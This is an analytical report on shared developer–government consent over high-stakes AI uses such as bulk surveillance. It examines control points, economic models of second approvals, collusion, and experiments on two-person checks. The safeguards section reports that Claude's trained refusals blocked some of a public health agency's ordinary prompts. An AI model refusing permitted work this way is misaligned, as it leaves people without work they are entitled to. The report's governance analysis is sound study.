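# Shared control of high-stakes AI uses by developers and governments

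## What shared consent means and who controls an AI model in government use

Shared consent is a rule under which a government may use an AI model for a defined purpose only if both the developer and the government client approve. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model, and the client is the ministry, armed service or agency that uses it. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court issued the order in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a deal for classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

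Suppose that at eleven at night an intelligence agency wants to use a model to search the phone, travel and payment records of millions of people, many of them citizens of the agency's own country. It is looking for associates of a man it believes is about to carry out an attack. The contract requires the developer's consent for such a search, and the agency says it has two hours. What does the person who answers the developer's phone need to know before consenting, and what happens if nobody answers?

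Shared consent can fail by allowing a use that should have been stopped or by blocking one that should have gone ahead. In the second case, an attack that the use was meant to prevent might follow.

The example includes citizens because developers' restrictions on surveillance focus on them. A commentary from the University of Oxford notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreign nationals. Even with citizens in the data, the search may not count as a restricted use. OpenAI's published language rules out "deliberate" tracking of US persons, including with personal data that the government has bought. An agency hunting one man could argue in good faith that it is not deliberately tracking the millions of other people in the data. *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays from Stanford, raises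 the same difficulty, noting that most people probably understand "mass surveillance" more broadly than federal regulators do. So before anyone can consent to a defined use, someone has to decide whether the search fits the definition.

### Shared consent and its weaker relatives

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the dual key on nuclear weapons, but Britain has a closer parallel in surveillance. *The double lock*, a guide from IPCO, the office that oversees British investigatory powers, describes how a minister and then a Judicial Commissioner must both approve a warrant for the most intrusive powers. This is shared consent in the full sense. Two officers of the same agency who must both sign would not qualify, since they answer to the same head. Both approvers in the British system are still public officials, whereas a company has shareholders, other customers and no public mandate.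 The British case therefore shows that two approvals can work inside a state, but leaves open whether a private firm could supply one of them.

Notice and later audit resemble shared consent but are weaker. With notice, the agency tells the developer about a search and runs it anyway. With later audit, somebody reads the logs afterwards. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that neither is control, because control requires identifiable people who can prevent or interrupt an action while that can still change the outcome. This is a little hard on audit, since an agency that expects one may behave better, but an audit cannot undo a search of a citizen's records.

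A one-sided veto comes closer to shared consent because its holder can stop a use, but nobody has to ask the holder first. An engineer at the developer can cut the search off only if they happen to be watching the system while it runs. Under shared consent, the search does not start until both parties have agreed to it.

Under a general contractual ban, both sides agree once that the client will not do certain things, and the client alone then judges whether a particular job is one of them. Anthropic's usage policy (the contract terms restricting how customers may use a model) worked this way for the Department of War. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it to be "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. An all-lawful-uses term removes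 even this contractual limit by letting the government use a model for anything the law allows. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include such a term.

### Six points of control

A consent clause has no practical effect unless the developer holds something the agency needs. In this report, a key is a power without which a use cannot proceed, and the keyholder is whoever may use or withhold that power. An AI model has six possible keys.

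The model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a usable copy can run it. A developer that has handed over a copy cannot count on regaining control of it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which OpenAI put the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on public sites in August 2025 for anyone to download. Nobody can block the use of those models. Their release also weakens control over other models, since an agency that is refused the use of one can turn to a downloadable model if it is good enough for the task.

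Whoever hosts a model runs the computers it operates on and can switch the service off. Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions* reports fears that contractors who own a missile defense system and license it to the Pentagon could shut it off or restrict it for arbitrary reasons. Governments can respond by hosting models themselves. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, OpenAI proposed to the White House in October 2025 that the government run frontier AI on infrastructure outside the constraints of the big cloud companies.

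Safeguards are technical measures that detect or limit certain uses. There are two kinds, and they work differently as a means of shared control. Monitoring filters sit outside the model, and whoever runs the system can adjust them or turn them off. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so every copy has them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. No one at Anthropic had reviewed those prompts and decided to refuse them. A trained refusal is in effect a decision that engineers made months earlier, without knowing the circumstances of the request.

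A developer can decline to supply the next model, which gives it some control over government use over the course of a year but can't stop an immediate use of the current model. The government also has some control over updates, because the Department of War and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use.

A usage policy gives the developer a right to object and usually a right to end the contract. OpenAI, for example, says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. A developer can use that right only if it finds out about the breach.

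The last candidates for keyholder are company employees with security clearances who work alongside the client. They may be the only people at the developer who can lawfully be told what the search is for. OpenAI promises cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop", but does not say that they can stop a job. The government grants the clearances, so the client can presumably remove a keyholder quickly. A developer cannot supply a new one at short notice, since the vetting that gave Anthropic its top-secret facility clearance took 18 months.

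Who holds each key depends heavily on where the model runs. The table lists the usual holder in three settings. "Isolated machines" are government computers with no connection to outside networks.

| Control point | Developer's own servers | Third party's government cloud | Government's isolated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Cloud company, on terms it agrees with the developer | Government client |
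| Hosting | Developer | Cloud company | Government client |
| Safeguards | Developer | Developer, cloud company or client, depending on the contract | Client for filters; developer only for refusals it trained in before delivery |
| Updates | Developer | Developer offers; cloud company and client test and accept | Developer offers; client tests and accepts |
| Usage policy | Developer, which can back it by cutting off service | Developer, often by way of the cloud company's contract | Developer on paper, with little chance of seeing a breach |
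| Cleared company staff | Developer assigns; client clears | Developer assigns; client clears | Developer assigns; client clears and controls entry to the site |

The arrangements in the middle column vary the most. OpenAI describes a cloud-only deployment in which it runs the safeguards itself, updates the filters and can check independently that the client has not crossed its red lines. Anthropic's arrangement also went through cloud partners, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the department's prompts and could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. The comparison is not quite even, because the first description is a company's public account of its own contract and the second comes from sworn evidence in a lawsuit. If the night-time agency had Anthropic's arrangement, the consent clause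 would work only if the agency chose to contact the company. With OpenAI's, a filter might flag the search, but it could not determine whether the man was dangerous.

### What the developer consents to

"The developer's consent" can mean three things, and the two-hour deadline bears on them very differently.

The parties can consent to a category of use months ahead, agreeing, for example, that the agency may search bulk travel records for suspects in attack plots. Nobody has to be woken to approve a search, and the developer learns what kind of work the agency does without learning about any target. British law already has a version of this. Under *Category authorisation*, the head of an intelligence service can authorise a whole category of bulk personal datasets once a Judicial Commissioner approves, and a dataset that fits the category then needs no further approval from a commissioner.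 *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code of practice for this regime, confines it to data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Phone and payment records would be hard to fit within that limit, which suggests that lawmakers were comfortable with category consent mainly where a mistake would do less harm. OpenAI's deal has a rougher version. It excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, and serving them would take a new agreement. With category consent, the developer gives up its view of individual cases, because the agency decides at the time whether a search fits the category.

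When consent takes the form of an exception, the contract forbids a use and the developer may lift the ban for a particular case. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered something like this in December 2025, and that the department would have had to call the company "in real time". Exceptions are meant to be rare, so the developer gets few requests. But a request is likely to come when the case is unusual, urgent and secret all at once, and the person who answers has little routine to follow.

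Requiring the developer's consent to each operation gives it the most say, but is the hardest arrangement to run. The agency has to wait for an answer before every search, and each request reveals to someone outside the government what the agency is looking for. Even requests without details show how busy the agency is. There could also be many requests. British authorities made just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023 across all investigatory powers, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025). That is nearly a thousand a day, though only the most intrusive powers go through the double lock.

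### Feasibility, credibility and abuse

Any proposal for shared consent, and any historical case that might support one, can fail in three separate ways.

Shared consent is feasible only if someone who knows enough can give it in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues list what a person needs in order to stop an AI system: information, authority, independence and time. The night-time call strains all four. Within two hours, the agency has to reach a keyholder with the right clearance, explain the case over a secure line and leave that person long enough to think. Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution, one of the essayists in Langlotz and colleagues, considers the whole idea unworkable. In her view, "Go ask Dario if that's OK" is no military doctrine (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive). Her objection is strong against consent to each operation, but it barely applies to consent to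 a category, because the agency would not have to ask Amodei on the night.

Neither the developer nor the agency knows everything relevant to the decision. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that a developer knows a model's capabilities and failures best, while the organisation using it knows the context of a particular action. The developer's employee might know that the model tends to mistake a shared address for a friendship, while the agency knows why it suspects the man. Wang concludes that the organisation that bears the consequences of an action should have the final say over it, and that developers should keep strong authority over which capabilities to release. But Wang is writing about businesses, and the argument is weaker here because if the search wrongly marks a citizen as a terrorist's associate, the citizen bears most of the consequences.

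A feasible rule also has to specify what happens when a keyholder does not answer. A fail-closed rule blocks the use, and a fail-open rule permits it. Britain's double lock fails open in an emergency, with a check afterwards. Under the section of the Investigatory Powers Act headed *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases* (2018), an official can issue an urgent warrant without a commissioner's prior approval. The commissioner then has until the end of the third working day after it is issued to approve or refuse it. For a warrant issued on a Friday night, that normally means Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses, the activity must stop and the commissioner may order the information destroyed, as IPCO's *Useful Definitions* explains. This check is much stronger than an ordinary audit, but it can come days after a two-hour search has finished.

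Credibility means that each side can expect the other to keep the bargain. The agency has to believe that the developer will be reachable and will not withhold consent to win better terms or good publicity. The developer has to believe that the agency will describe its searches honestly and will not routinely claim emergencies. The developer has no obvious way to check the two hours. Penalties on both sides are blunt. Terminating a whole contract over one doubtful search is so drastic that an agency may not expect it. The government can shut a developer out, as when the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the company's challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington as still open in November.

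Either party, or both together, could abuse shared consent. A developer could refuse a lawful search to please its other customers or to settle a political score, and Zegart's complaint that nobody elected the company applies here. An agency could use the attack story as cover for looking up journalists, which requiring the developer's consent is supposed to help prevent. But shared consent offers no protection against the two acting together. The developer wants the contract and the agency wants the search, so both may prefer to approve it quickly, and each can afterwards point to the other's approval.

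A high approval rate does not show whether the second signature has become routine. IPCO reports that Judicial Commissioners refused few applications in 2023, as in earlier years, but that could also mean that officials prepare applications carefully because they expect a judge to read them. The same figures would be even harder to interpret if a developer took the commissioner's place, because the developer is paid by the party whose requests it approves.

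## What theory predicts when a second approval is required

Economists treat requiring a second approval as a trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations whose members sometimes make both mistakes. It calls an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs every member's approval, and a polyarchy if any one member's approval is enough. Shared consent is a two-member hierarchy in this sense, even though neither the developer nor the agency is the other's superior.

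### How errors combine

Suppose each keyholder, judging independently, wrongly approves an improper request with probability a and wrongly refuses a proper one with probability r. An improper request is one that both keyholders would refuse if they knew all the facts. It goes ahead only if both wrongly approve it, which has probability a². A proper request needs both approvals, so the probability that at least one keyholder blocks it is 1 − (1 − r)². If a = 0.10 and r = 0.05, rates chosen only for illustration, requiring a second approval cuts the probability of wrongly approving an improper request from 0.10 to 0.01 and raises the probability of wrongly refusing a proper one from 0.05 to 0.0975.

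Dividing one error by ten while doubling the other looks like a bargain, but proper requests are presumably much more common than improper ones. Let b be the share of requests that are improper, L the loss from a wrong approval and C the cost of a wrong refusal. The average loss per request with one key is

b·L·a + (1 − b)·C·r

and with two keys it is

b·L·a² + (1 − b)·C·(2r − r²).

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which the second key pays:

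b·L·a(1 − a) > (1 − b)·C·r(1 − r).

Requiring a second key is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work it blocks. If one request in a hundred is improper, the harm from letting an improper request through (L) has to be at least about 52 times the loss from blocking a proper one (C). Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are improper. A single keyholder lets 10 of them through and two keyholders let through only one, so the second stops nine more. But the second keyholder also blocks about 470 more of the 9,900 proper requests, or about 52 for each additional improper request stopped.

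The threshold depends heavily on b. If one request in ten is improper, L need only be about five times C. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, reach the same conclusion more generally, finding that an organisation should have fewer levels of approval when its mix of projects is better. The threshold counts against a second key for the night-time search. If the search would prevent an attack, C is enormous, and it is hard to argue that an improper search of the same records would be 52 times worse. A second key makes more sense where a refusal does little harm, as with a search that can wait a week, or where improper requests are common.

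### When both keyholders read the same briefing

The agency would probably write the briefing on which the developer's employee relies, and a misleading briefing could fool both keyholders at once. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes (0 when they err independently, 1 when they always err together), the chance of a joint wrong approval is

a² + ρ·a(1 − a).

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both keyholders err is 0.055, more than five times the figure for independent keyholders. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) connects this kind of correlation to a model in which voters follow an opinion leader. Here, the briefing could have the leader's influence. If each keyholder adopts the briefing's conclusion with probability q and otherwise judges alone, and the briefing and the keyholders all have the same error rates, the correlation is q². A correlation of 0.5 therefore means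 that each keyholder follows the briefing about seven times in ten, which seems plausible late at night.

If the keyholders' mistakes are equally correlated on proper and improper requests, the second key blocks fewer of both, and the threshold in the cost-benefit test stays at 52. The threshold rises if the keyholders err together mainly on improper requests, as they might when an agency with something to hide writes a persuasive cover story. With a correlation of 0.5 on improper requests and none on proper ones, it doubles to about 105.

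Asking an AI model for a second opinion may not help much. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. They estimated that the underlying scores that produce the votes had an average correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. With a = 0.10, the probability that two such models both approve wrongly would be about 0.04. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was close to 1. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. A developer would naturally check a request with its own model, which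 may well be the one the agency used to prepare it.

People can also undermine a second check by trusting it. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. The design writer Don Norman summarises one of Sagan's mechanisms as shirking, in which people check less thoroughly when they know that others will check too. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of upside-down switches, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. If relying on each other raised each keyholder's wrong approval rate from 0.10 to 0.32, two keyholders would let through about as many improper searches as one careful keyholder. Laboratory experiments can test whether people relax that much.

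### Delay, silence and the always/never dilemma

Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential approvals take longer than simultaneous ones. Reviewing in sequence saves effort because the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved. An agency, for example, would be unlikely to send a developer searches it had already rejected. But if waiting causes a loss of even 1 percent of C on every proper request, the threshold rises from 52 to 63. With a correlation of 0.5 on both kinds of request, it rises to 74, because a second keyholder who mostly repeats the first's decisions adds just as much delay.

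When the agency reviews requests first and screens out nine-tenths of the improper ones, only about one in 940 of those that reach the developer is improper. With these error rates, if the developer does not answer, fail-open does less harm than fail-closed unless L is more than about 940 times C. So when L is between 52 and 940 times C, the developer's judgement is worth having, but its silence should not block a search.

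The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 requests, 100 of them improper. In the last two rows, the agency cannot reach the developer one time in ten. The last column gives the ratio of L to C at which the arrangement becomes better than a single key, not counting any harm from waiting.

| Arrangement | Improper requests approved | Proper requests blocked | L ÷ C needed |
|---|---|---|---|
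| One key | 10 | 495 | – |
| Two independent keys | 1 | 965 | 52 |
| Two keys, correlation 0.5 on all requests | 5.5 | 730 | 52 |
| Two keys, correlation 0.5 on improper requests only | 5.5 | 965 | 105 |
| Two independent keys, fail-closed | 0.9 | 1,859 | 150 |
| Two independent keys, fail-open | 1.9 | 918 | 52 |

The case for a fail-open rule no longer holds if the agency can choose when to make its requests. An official who wants to look up a journalist could wait until the developer's line is down, or falsely claim that it was. If half of the requests made during outages were improper, a fail-closed rule would do less harm whenever L was more than about ten times C.

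Designers of nuclear command systems face an extreme version of this choice. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to the US Senate, calls it the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be available on a valid order, even after a surprise attack, because otherwise an enemy has a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. A coded lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it can also prevent a valid launch if the crew cannot get the code. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", leaving the country unable to respond. He sees no single best balance between "always" and "never". In the terms used above, L and C are both vast and nobody knows b, so we cannot settle the question with a ratio. Most AI uses have lower stakes and happen far more often, which makes it possible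 to count the mistakes.

If a second approver might not respond in time, one solution is for them to give permission beforehand. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe how President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to reach him. Up to seven senior commanders held this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The arrangement works only if the commander already has everything needed to give a launch order. No lock can then prevent an unauthorised order, which would look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command. Similarly, a developer that let an agency proceed without its approval in emergencies would have to leave a fully working model in the agency's hands. The developer would then depend on the agency's honesty, without the authority that a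 president has over a general.

Tight control can fail as well. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who find a procedure too cumbersome invent work-arounds that their superiors do not know about or fully understand. Norman adds that the most dedicated workers do this because they want to get the job done. For example, an analyst who has twice waited an hour for the developer's consent may run the third search on a weaker model that requires no approval.

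### Hold-up

The analysis so far assumes that every refusal is an honest judgement. Sah and Stiglitz state that members of the organisations they model share the same objectives and differ only in what they believe. But a developer and a government agency want different things, and the developer could withhold its approval to get something other than a better decision.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his revised Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract for coal, but it cannot cover everything, and ten years later the mine can lawfully deliver coal with a high ash content, which is expensive to burn. The plant has no other mine nearby, so the mine's owner can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Economists call this hold-up, and it is possible because the mine's owner has the residual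 control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart (1986) stress in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that when one party buys these rights, the other loses them.

An agency that builds its searches around one model is in the same position as the power plant. Its contract may mention "mass surveillance" without specifying whether searching millions of records for one man counts. If the developer has the right to decide, it can ask for a higher fee or a better position in the next competition before approving the search. An agency that foresees this will avoid depending on one developer, perhaps by keeping a second supplier or running a downloadable model itself, even if this costs more.

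Hart's formal models assume that both sides have the same information when they renegotiate and that they reach an efficient bargain. Hold-up then affects who gets the money and how much each side invests beforehand, but the deal still goes through. If shared consent worked this way, it would fail at its purpose, because the developer would charge for improper searches instead of stopping them. A contract could fix all fees in advance and forbid the developer from asking for anything in return for its consent, but a tacit understanding about the next contract would be much harder to rule out.

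Another danger is that the second approver reviews requests carelessly. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model the choice between providing a public service in-house and hiring a contractor. In their model, a private contractor has a stronger incentive than a public employee both to improve quality and to cut costs, but typically cuts costs too far because it ignores the harm to aspects of quality that a contract can't specify. Careful review is one such aspect, since a contract can require an answer within twenty minutes but can hardly require the reviewer to spend that time thinking. Government reviewers would have less reason to skimp, but both approvals would then come from within the state.

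Control can also shift with circumstances. Hart describes research by Kaplan and Strömberg on start-up financing, which found that investors often gain control if a company's earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level. By analogy, the developer's veto could lapse in an emergency, but somebody other than the agency would have to certify the emergency. Investors can check a company's accounts, whereas an agency that declared the emergency itself might not be allowed to show its evidence.

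### Vetoes and the power to propose

Political scientists have a theory of vetoes that does not depend on money. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their preferences and more united internally. If the status quo is that no search takes place, the developer can preserve it by refusing, though a fail-open rule removes much of that advantage.

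The agency also has an advantage, because it writes the request. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis calls someone who makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals an agenda setter, and expects that player to propose the option it likes best among those the others would accept. Suppose the agency wants to search two million people's records, and the developer would prefer a search of ten thousand but would accept either to stop an attack. The agency will ask for two million. A developer that can only say yes or no therefore has less influence than it appears to, and might benefit more from the right to propose a narrower search than from its veto.

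### Why a promise to respect the veto is weak

Both theories take the rules as given, but a government may be able to change them. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 1999) quotes Hart's definition of ownership as the right to use an asset in any way not inconsistent with a prior contract, custom or law. When two companies share control, neither writes the law, but a government can pass a statute that overrides the developer's veto. It may also be able to requisition the model or order the company to supply it, as US officials threatened to do to Anthropic in 2026, or it can buy from someone else.

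Economists call a promise credible if the party that made it will still want to keep it when the time comes. Suppose that overriding the veto once brings the government a gain G, and that respecting it brings a benefit V in every later period, through continued supply and the trust of other companies. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the government gives to the next period relative to the present one. If an override ends the relationship, the government keeps its promise only when

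G ≤ δV / (1 − δ).

The right side falls from 9V at δ = 0.9 to V at δ = 0.5. An official who expects to leave office soon, or to change supplier next year, has a low δ. A good alternative model lowers V. The parties wrote the promise for emergencies, but it is weakest then because G is highest.

The obvious remedy is to make the rule harder to change. Tsebelis reviews economic research, starting with Kydland and Prescott in 1977, on how governments can credibly commit not to interfere in the economy. One study, by Witold Henisz, found higher growth and investment in countries whose political systems could not easily rewrite the rules. If the developer's veto were in a statute, an agency could not remove it without the legislature, and a court could order the agency to comply in the meantime. This works better where the same group does not control both the legislature and the executive. A contract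 clause that a minister can delete at the next renewal gives much less protection than a statute.

Publicity can also deter overrides. A secret override puts little of V at risk, but if the agency had to report each one to a legislative committee within a few days, other suppliers might hear of it, which would put more of V at risk. If every major supplier's contract had the same term, the agency would gain nothing by switching, but a single company willing to accept an all-lawful-uses term would give it a reason to switch again.

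The developer can also make itself difficult to replace. Hart notes that the power plant gains little by buying the coal mine if the mine's manager is indispensable, because the manager can still demand a huge raise. Likewise, a government that seized a model might be unable to maintain or improve it without the engineers who built it. But this protection would take time to work, since a seized copy would still run at first. A developer that the government cannot replace is also in the best position to demand concessions from it. Any design that relies on making the developer hard to replace therefore makes the government's promise more believable but the developer's promise less believable.

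### Collusion

None of this helps when both keyholders want the same improper thing. Two keyholders who collude approve an improper search every time, whereas two honest ones whose mistakes are perfectly correlated approve it only as often as a single keyholder would, one time in ten in the example. If the developer and the agency both stand to gain from 5 percent of improper requests and judge the rest independently, their rate of joint wrong approval is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. That is six times the rate for honest keyholders who judge every request independently. Making either of them better at spotting improper requests would barely change it.

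Tsebelis quotes James Madison's argument for a second legislative chamber, which is that the less alike two bodies are, the less likely they are to join in "sinister combinations". A company and a ministry are unlike each other, but the ministry pays the company, which gives them a shared interest that Madison's two chambers were not supposed to have. If both want a search that the public would not want, stopping it requires a third person who gains nothing from the contract.

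### Where a company and its government depart from the models

The two keyholders would not be equally good judges, as the calculation so far has assumed. Let the agency's error rates be a₁ and r₁ and the developer's a₂ and r₂. The condition for the developer's key to pay becomes

b·L·a₁(1 − a₂) > (1 − b)·C·(1 − r₁)·r₂.

Suppose the developer knows little about the case, so it approves half of the improper requests it sees and refuses a fifth of the proper ones. With the agency's rates unchanged, L now has to be about 376 times C. Showing the developer more information would improve its judgement, but it would also make the developer's mistakes more correlated with the agency's if the agency chooses what to show.

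The keyholders also do not bear all the losses that the formula counts, because a wrong approval mostly harms citizens. An agency that gave this harm only a tenth of its real weight would want a second key only where L was more than about 520 times C. A developer may instead favor refusal, because it could lose customers over a surveillance scandal, while the public may never learn of a search it refused. The agency and the developer could therefore disagree about whether to run a search even if they agreed on all the facts.

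## Experiments on two-person approval

The formula for two independent keys assumes that both keyholders judge as carefully and honestly as they would alone. If they don't, adding a second keyholder prevents fewer wrong approvals than the formula predicts. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly in bribery games, where the second person is there to prevent misconduct, and in hospitals, where a second nurse is there to catch medication errors.

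### Bribing two officials

The four-eyes principle, a common rule against corruption, requires at least two people to approve a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player, acting as a firm, could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units to do the firm a favour worth 16. Each favour cost the public 24 units, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two had to agree. Two officials who disagreed saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute, after which either could stop the deal by refusing.

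Officials deciding alone completed 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals. Two officials deciding independently at that rate would have completed about 6 percent. The actual pairs completed 47 percent when each official received the whole bribe, and 42 percent when they had to split it.

The same players stayed together for ten rounds, which helps explain this. An official who took a bribe and did nothing in return saved 4 units, but risked getting less from the firm later. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at recognizing that keeping their side of the bargain was more profitable in the long run, and that talk of profit displaced concern for the public in their messages. A developer and an agency that both hope to renew a contract have a similar reason to do each other favors. The experiment was small, though, with 64 groups across all its versions, and participants earned about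 €14 on average.

In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both in offering and in taking bribes, although German women were less corrupt in groups than alone.

In contrast, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found that requiring a second person's agreement reduced bribes when people played repeatedly, though it made no difference when they played once. In their experiment, the second person was on the briber's side, so two players had to agree before they could pay an official. Horten (2018) notes in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that these two bribers could not talk to each other, whereas the decision-makers in the other two experiments could.

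Horten tested whether talking was the reason, with 177 participants at the University of Passau. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding on a bribe. The chat barely changed how often each official accepted (52 percent, against 50 percent without it), but the share of bribes that both accepted rose from 25 to 41 percent. On these figures, the correlation between the two officials' decisions rose from about zero to nearly 0.6. They also refused together more often, so they disagreed much less often. This matters because a second key stops a use only when its holder disagrees with the first. But this was a student project with almost no stakes. Nobody earned any money, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper.

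### When a partner makes dishonesty easier

In Schikora's game, the officials could blame the firm for starting the bribery. Weisel and Shalvi's *Corrupt Collaboration* (2015) used a game with no briber. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match in about 17 percent of rounds. The 20 pairs in the main version reported matches in 82 percent of rounds, and half of the second players claimed a match in all 20 rounds. People who played both roles alone claimed matches in 55 percent of rounds.

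Paying the second player a flat €1 per round reduced the share of reported matches to about 42 percent. Paying the first player a flat fee instead had almost as large an effect, even though only the second player could complete a match. Removing one person's stake halved the reported matches, but they were still more than twice as common as honest play would produce. A developer's duty officer on a fixed salary is a little like the player on the flat fee, except that the officer's employer still profits from the agency's business.

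Weisel and Shalvi got similar results in Britain, and doubling the payoffs there made no difference. Another team repeated the main version and found the same pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. Lying increased as a task went on, and people lied more when their partners lied, when the financial incentives were high, and when no third party was harmed. The last finding offers some hope for shared consent, since an improper search harms the people whose records it covers. Leib and colleagues suggest making harm to third parties more prominent to groups that might lie. But Schikora's pairs knew that their deals cost the public money and went ahead anyway. A keyholder approving a search of two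 million records will probably find it even harder to picture the people affected.

Partners in most of these games had no reason to betray each other. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024) let players who cheated the experimenter together also cheat each other. Joint cheating persisted when everyone in a group of six could see what the others had previously reported. With less information, players betrayed each other and collaborated poorly. This suggests rotating duty officers so that an agency official can't learn which of them will go along with an improper request.

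Rotation would not remove every source of trust between the two sides. Andrighetto and colleagues also discuss the sociologist Diego Gambetta's idea that criminals can trust each other if each holds damaging information about the other. After one improper search, the developer and the agency would each have a record of the other's approval. If only those two can see the records, logging every decision might sustain a corrupt arrangement.

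Checking can also make people trust the checker less. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) had participants report their own performance to a leader who could verify it. Participants who had the chance to cheat saw leaders who checked less often as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. An agency may therefore prefer dealing with an officer who asks few questions, but that preference would be a poor basis for choosing who stays in the job.

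An outsider who can expose a corrupt deal seems to make one less likely. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, in which there was substantially less bribery when a separate monitor might detect, report and penalise it. The developer's officer could monitor the agency in this way, but only if the officer has somebody to report to. The result also supports adding a third person with no stake in the contract.

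### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals offer a better test of honest error, because most nurses who double-check a medicine are not trying to deceive anyone. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately verifies the drug, the dose and other details. In a primed double-check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose, and the second nurse may then only look to confirm it.

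Hospitals often require independent checks but get primed ones. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children in an Australian hospital. Hospital policy required independent checks for nearly 70 percent of the doses. Of those, 1 percent received an independent check and 93 percent a primed one. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a check and 71 without one. Very few of the doses that required a check went without one, so the comparison is imprecise, and the observers could not rule out that the unchecked doses were easier.

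Earlier research gives little more support. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged only three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses double-checked as required. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

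These results mostly concern primed checks, or checks that researchers did not classify. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial comparing single checking with double checking in which independence was enforced. They put 82 nurses through two-hour simulations with planted errors, and each pair used both methods. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7 percent.

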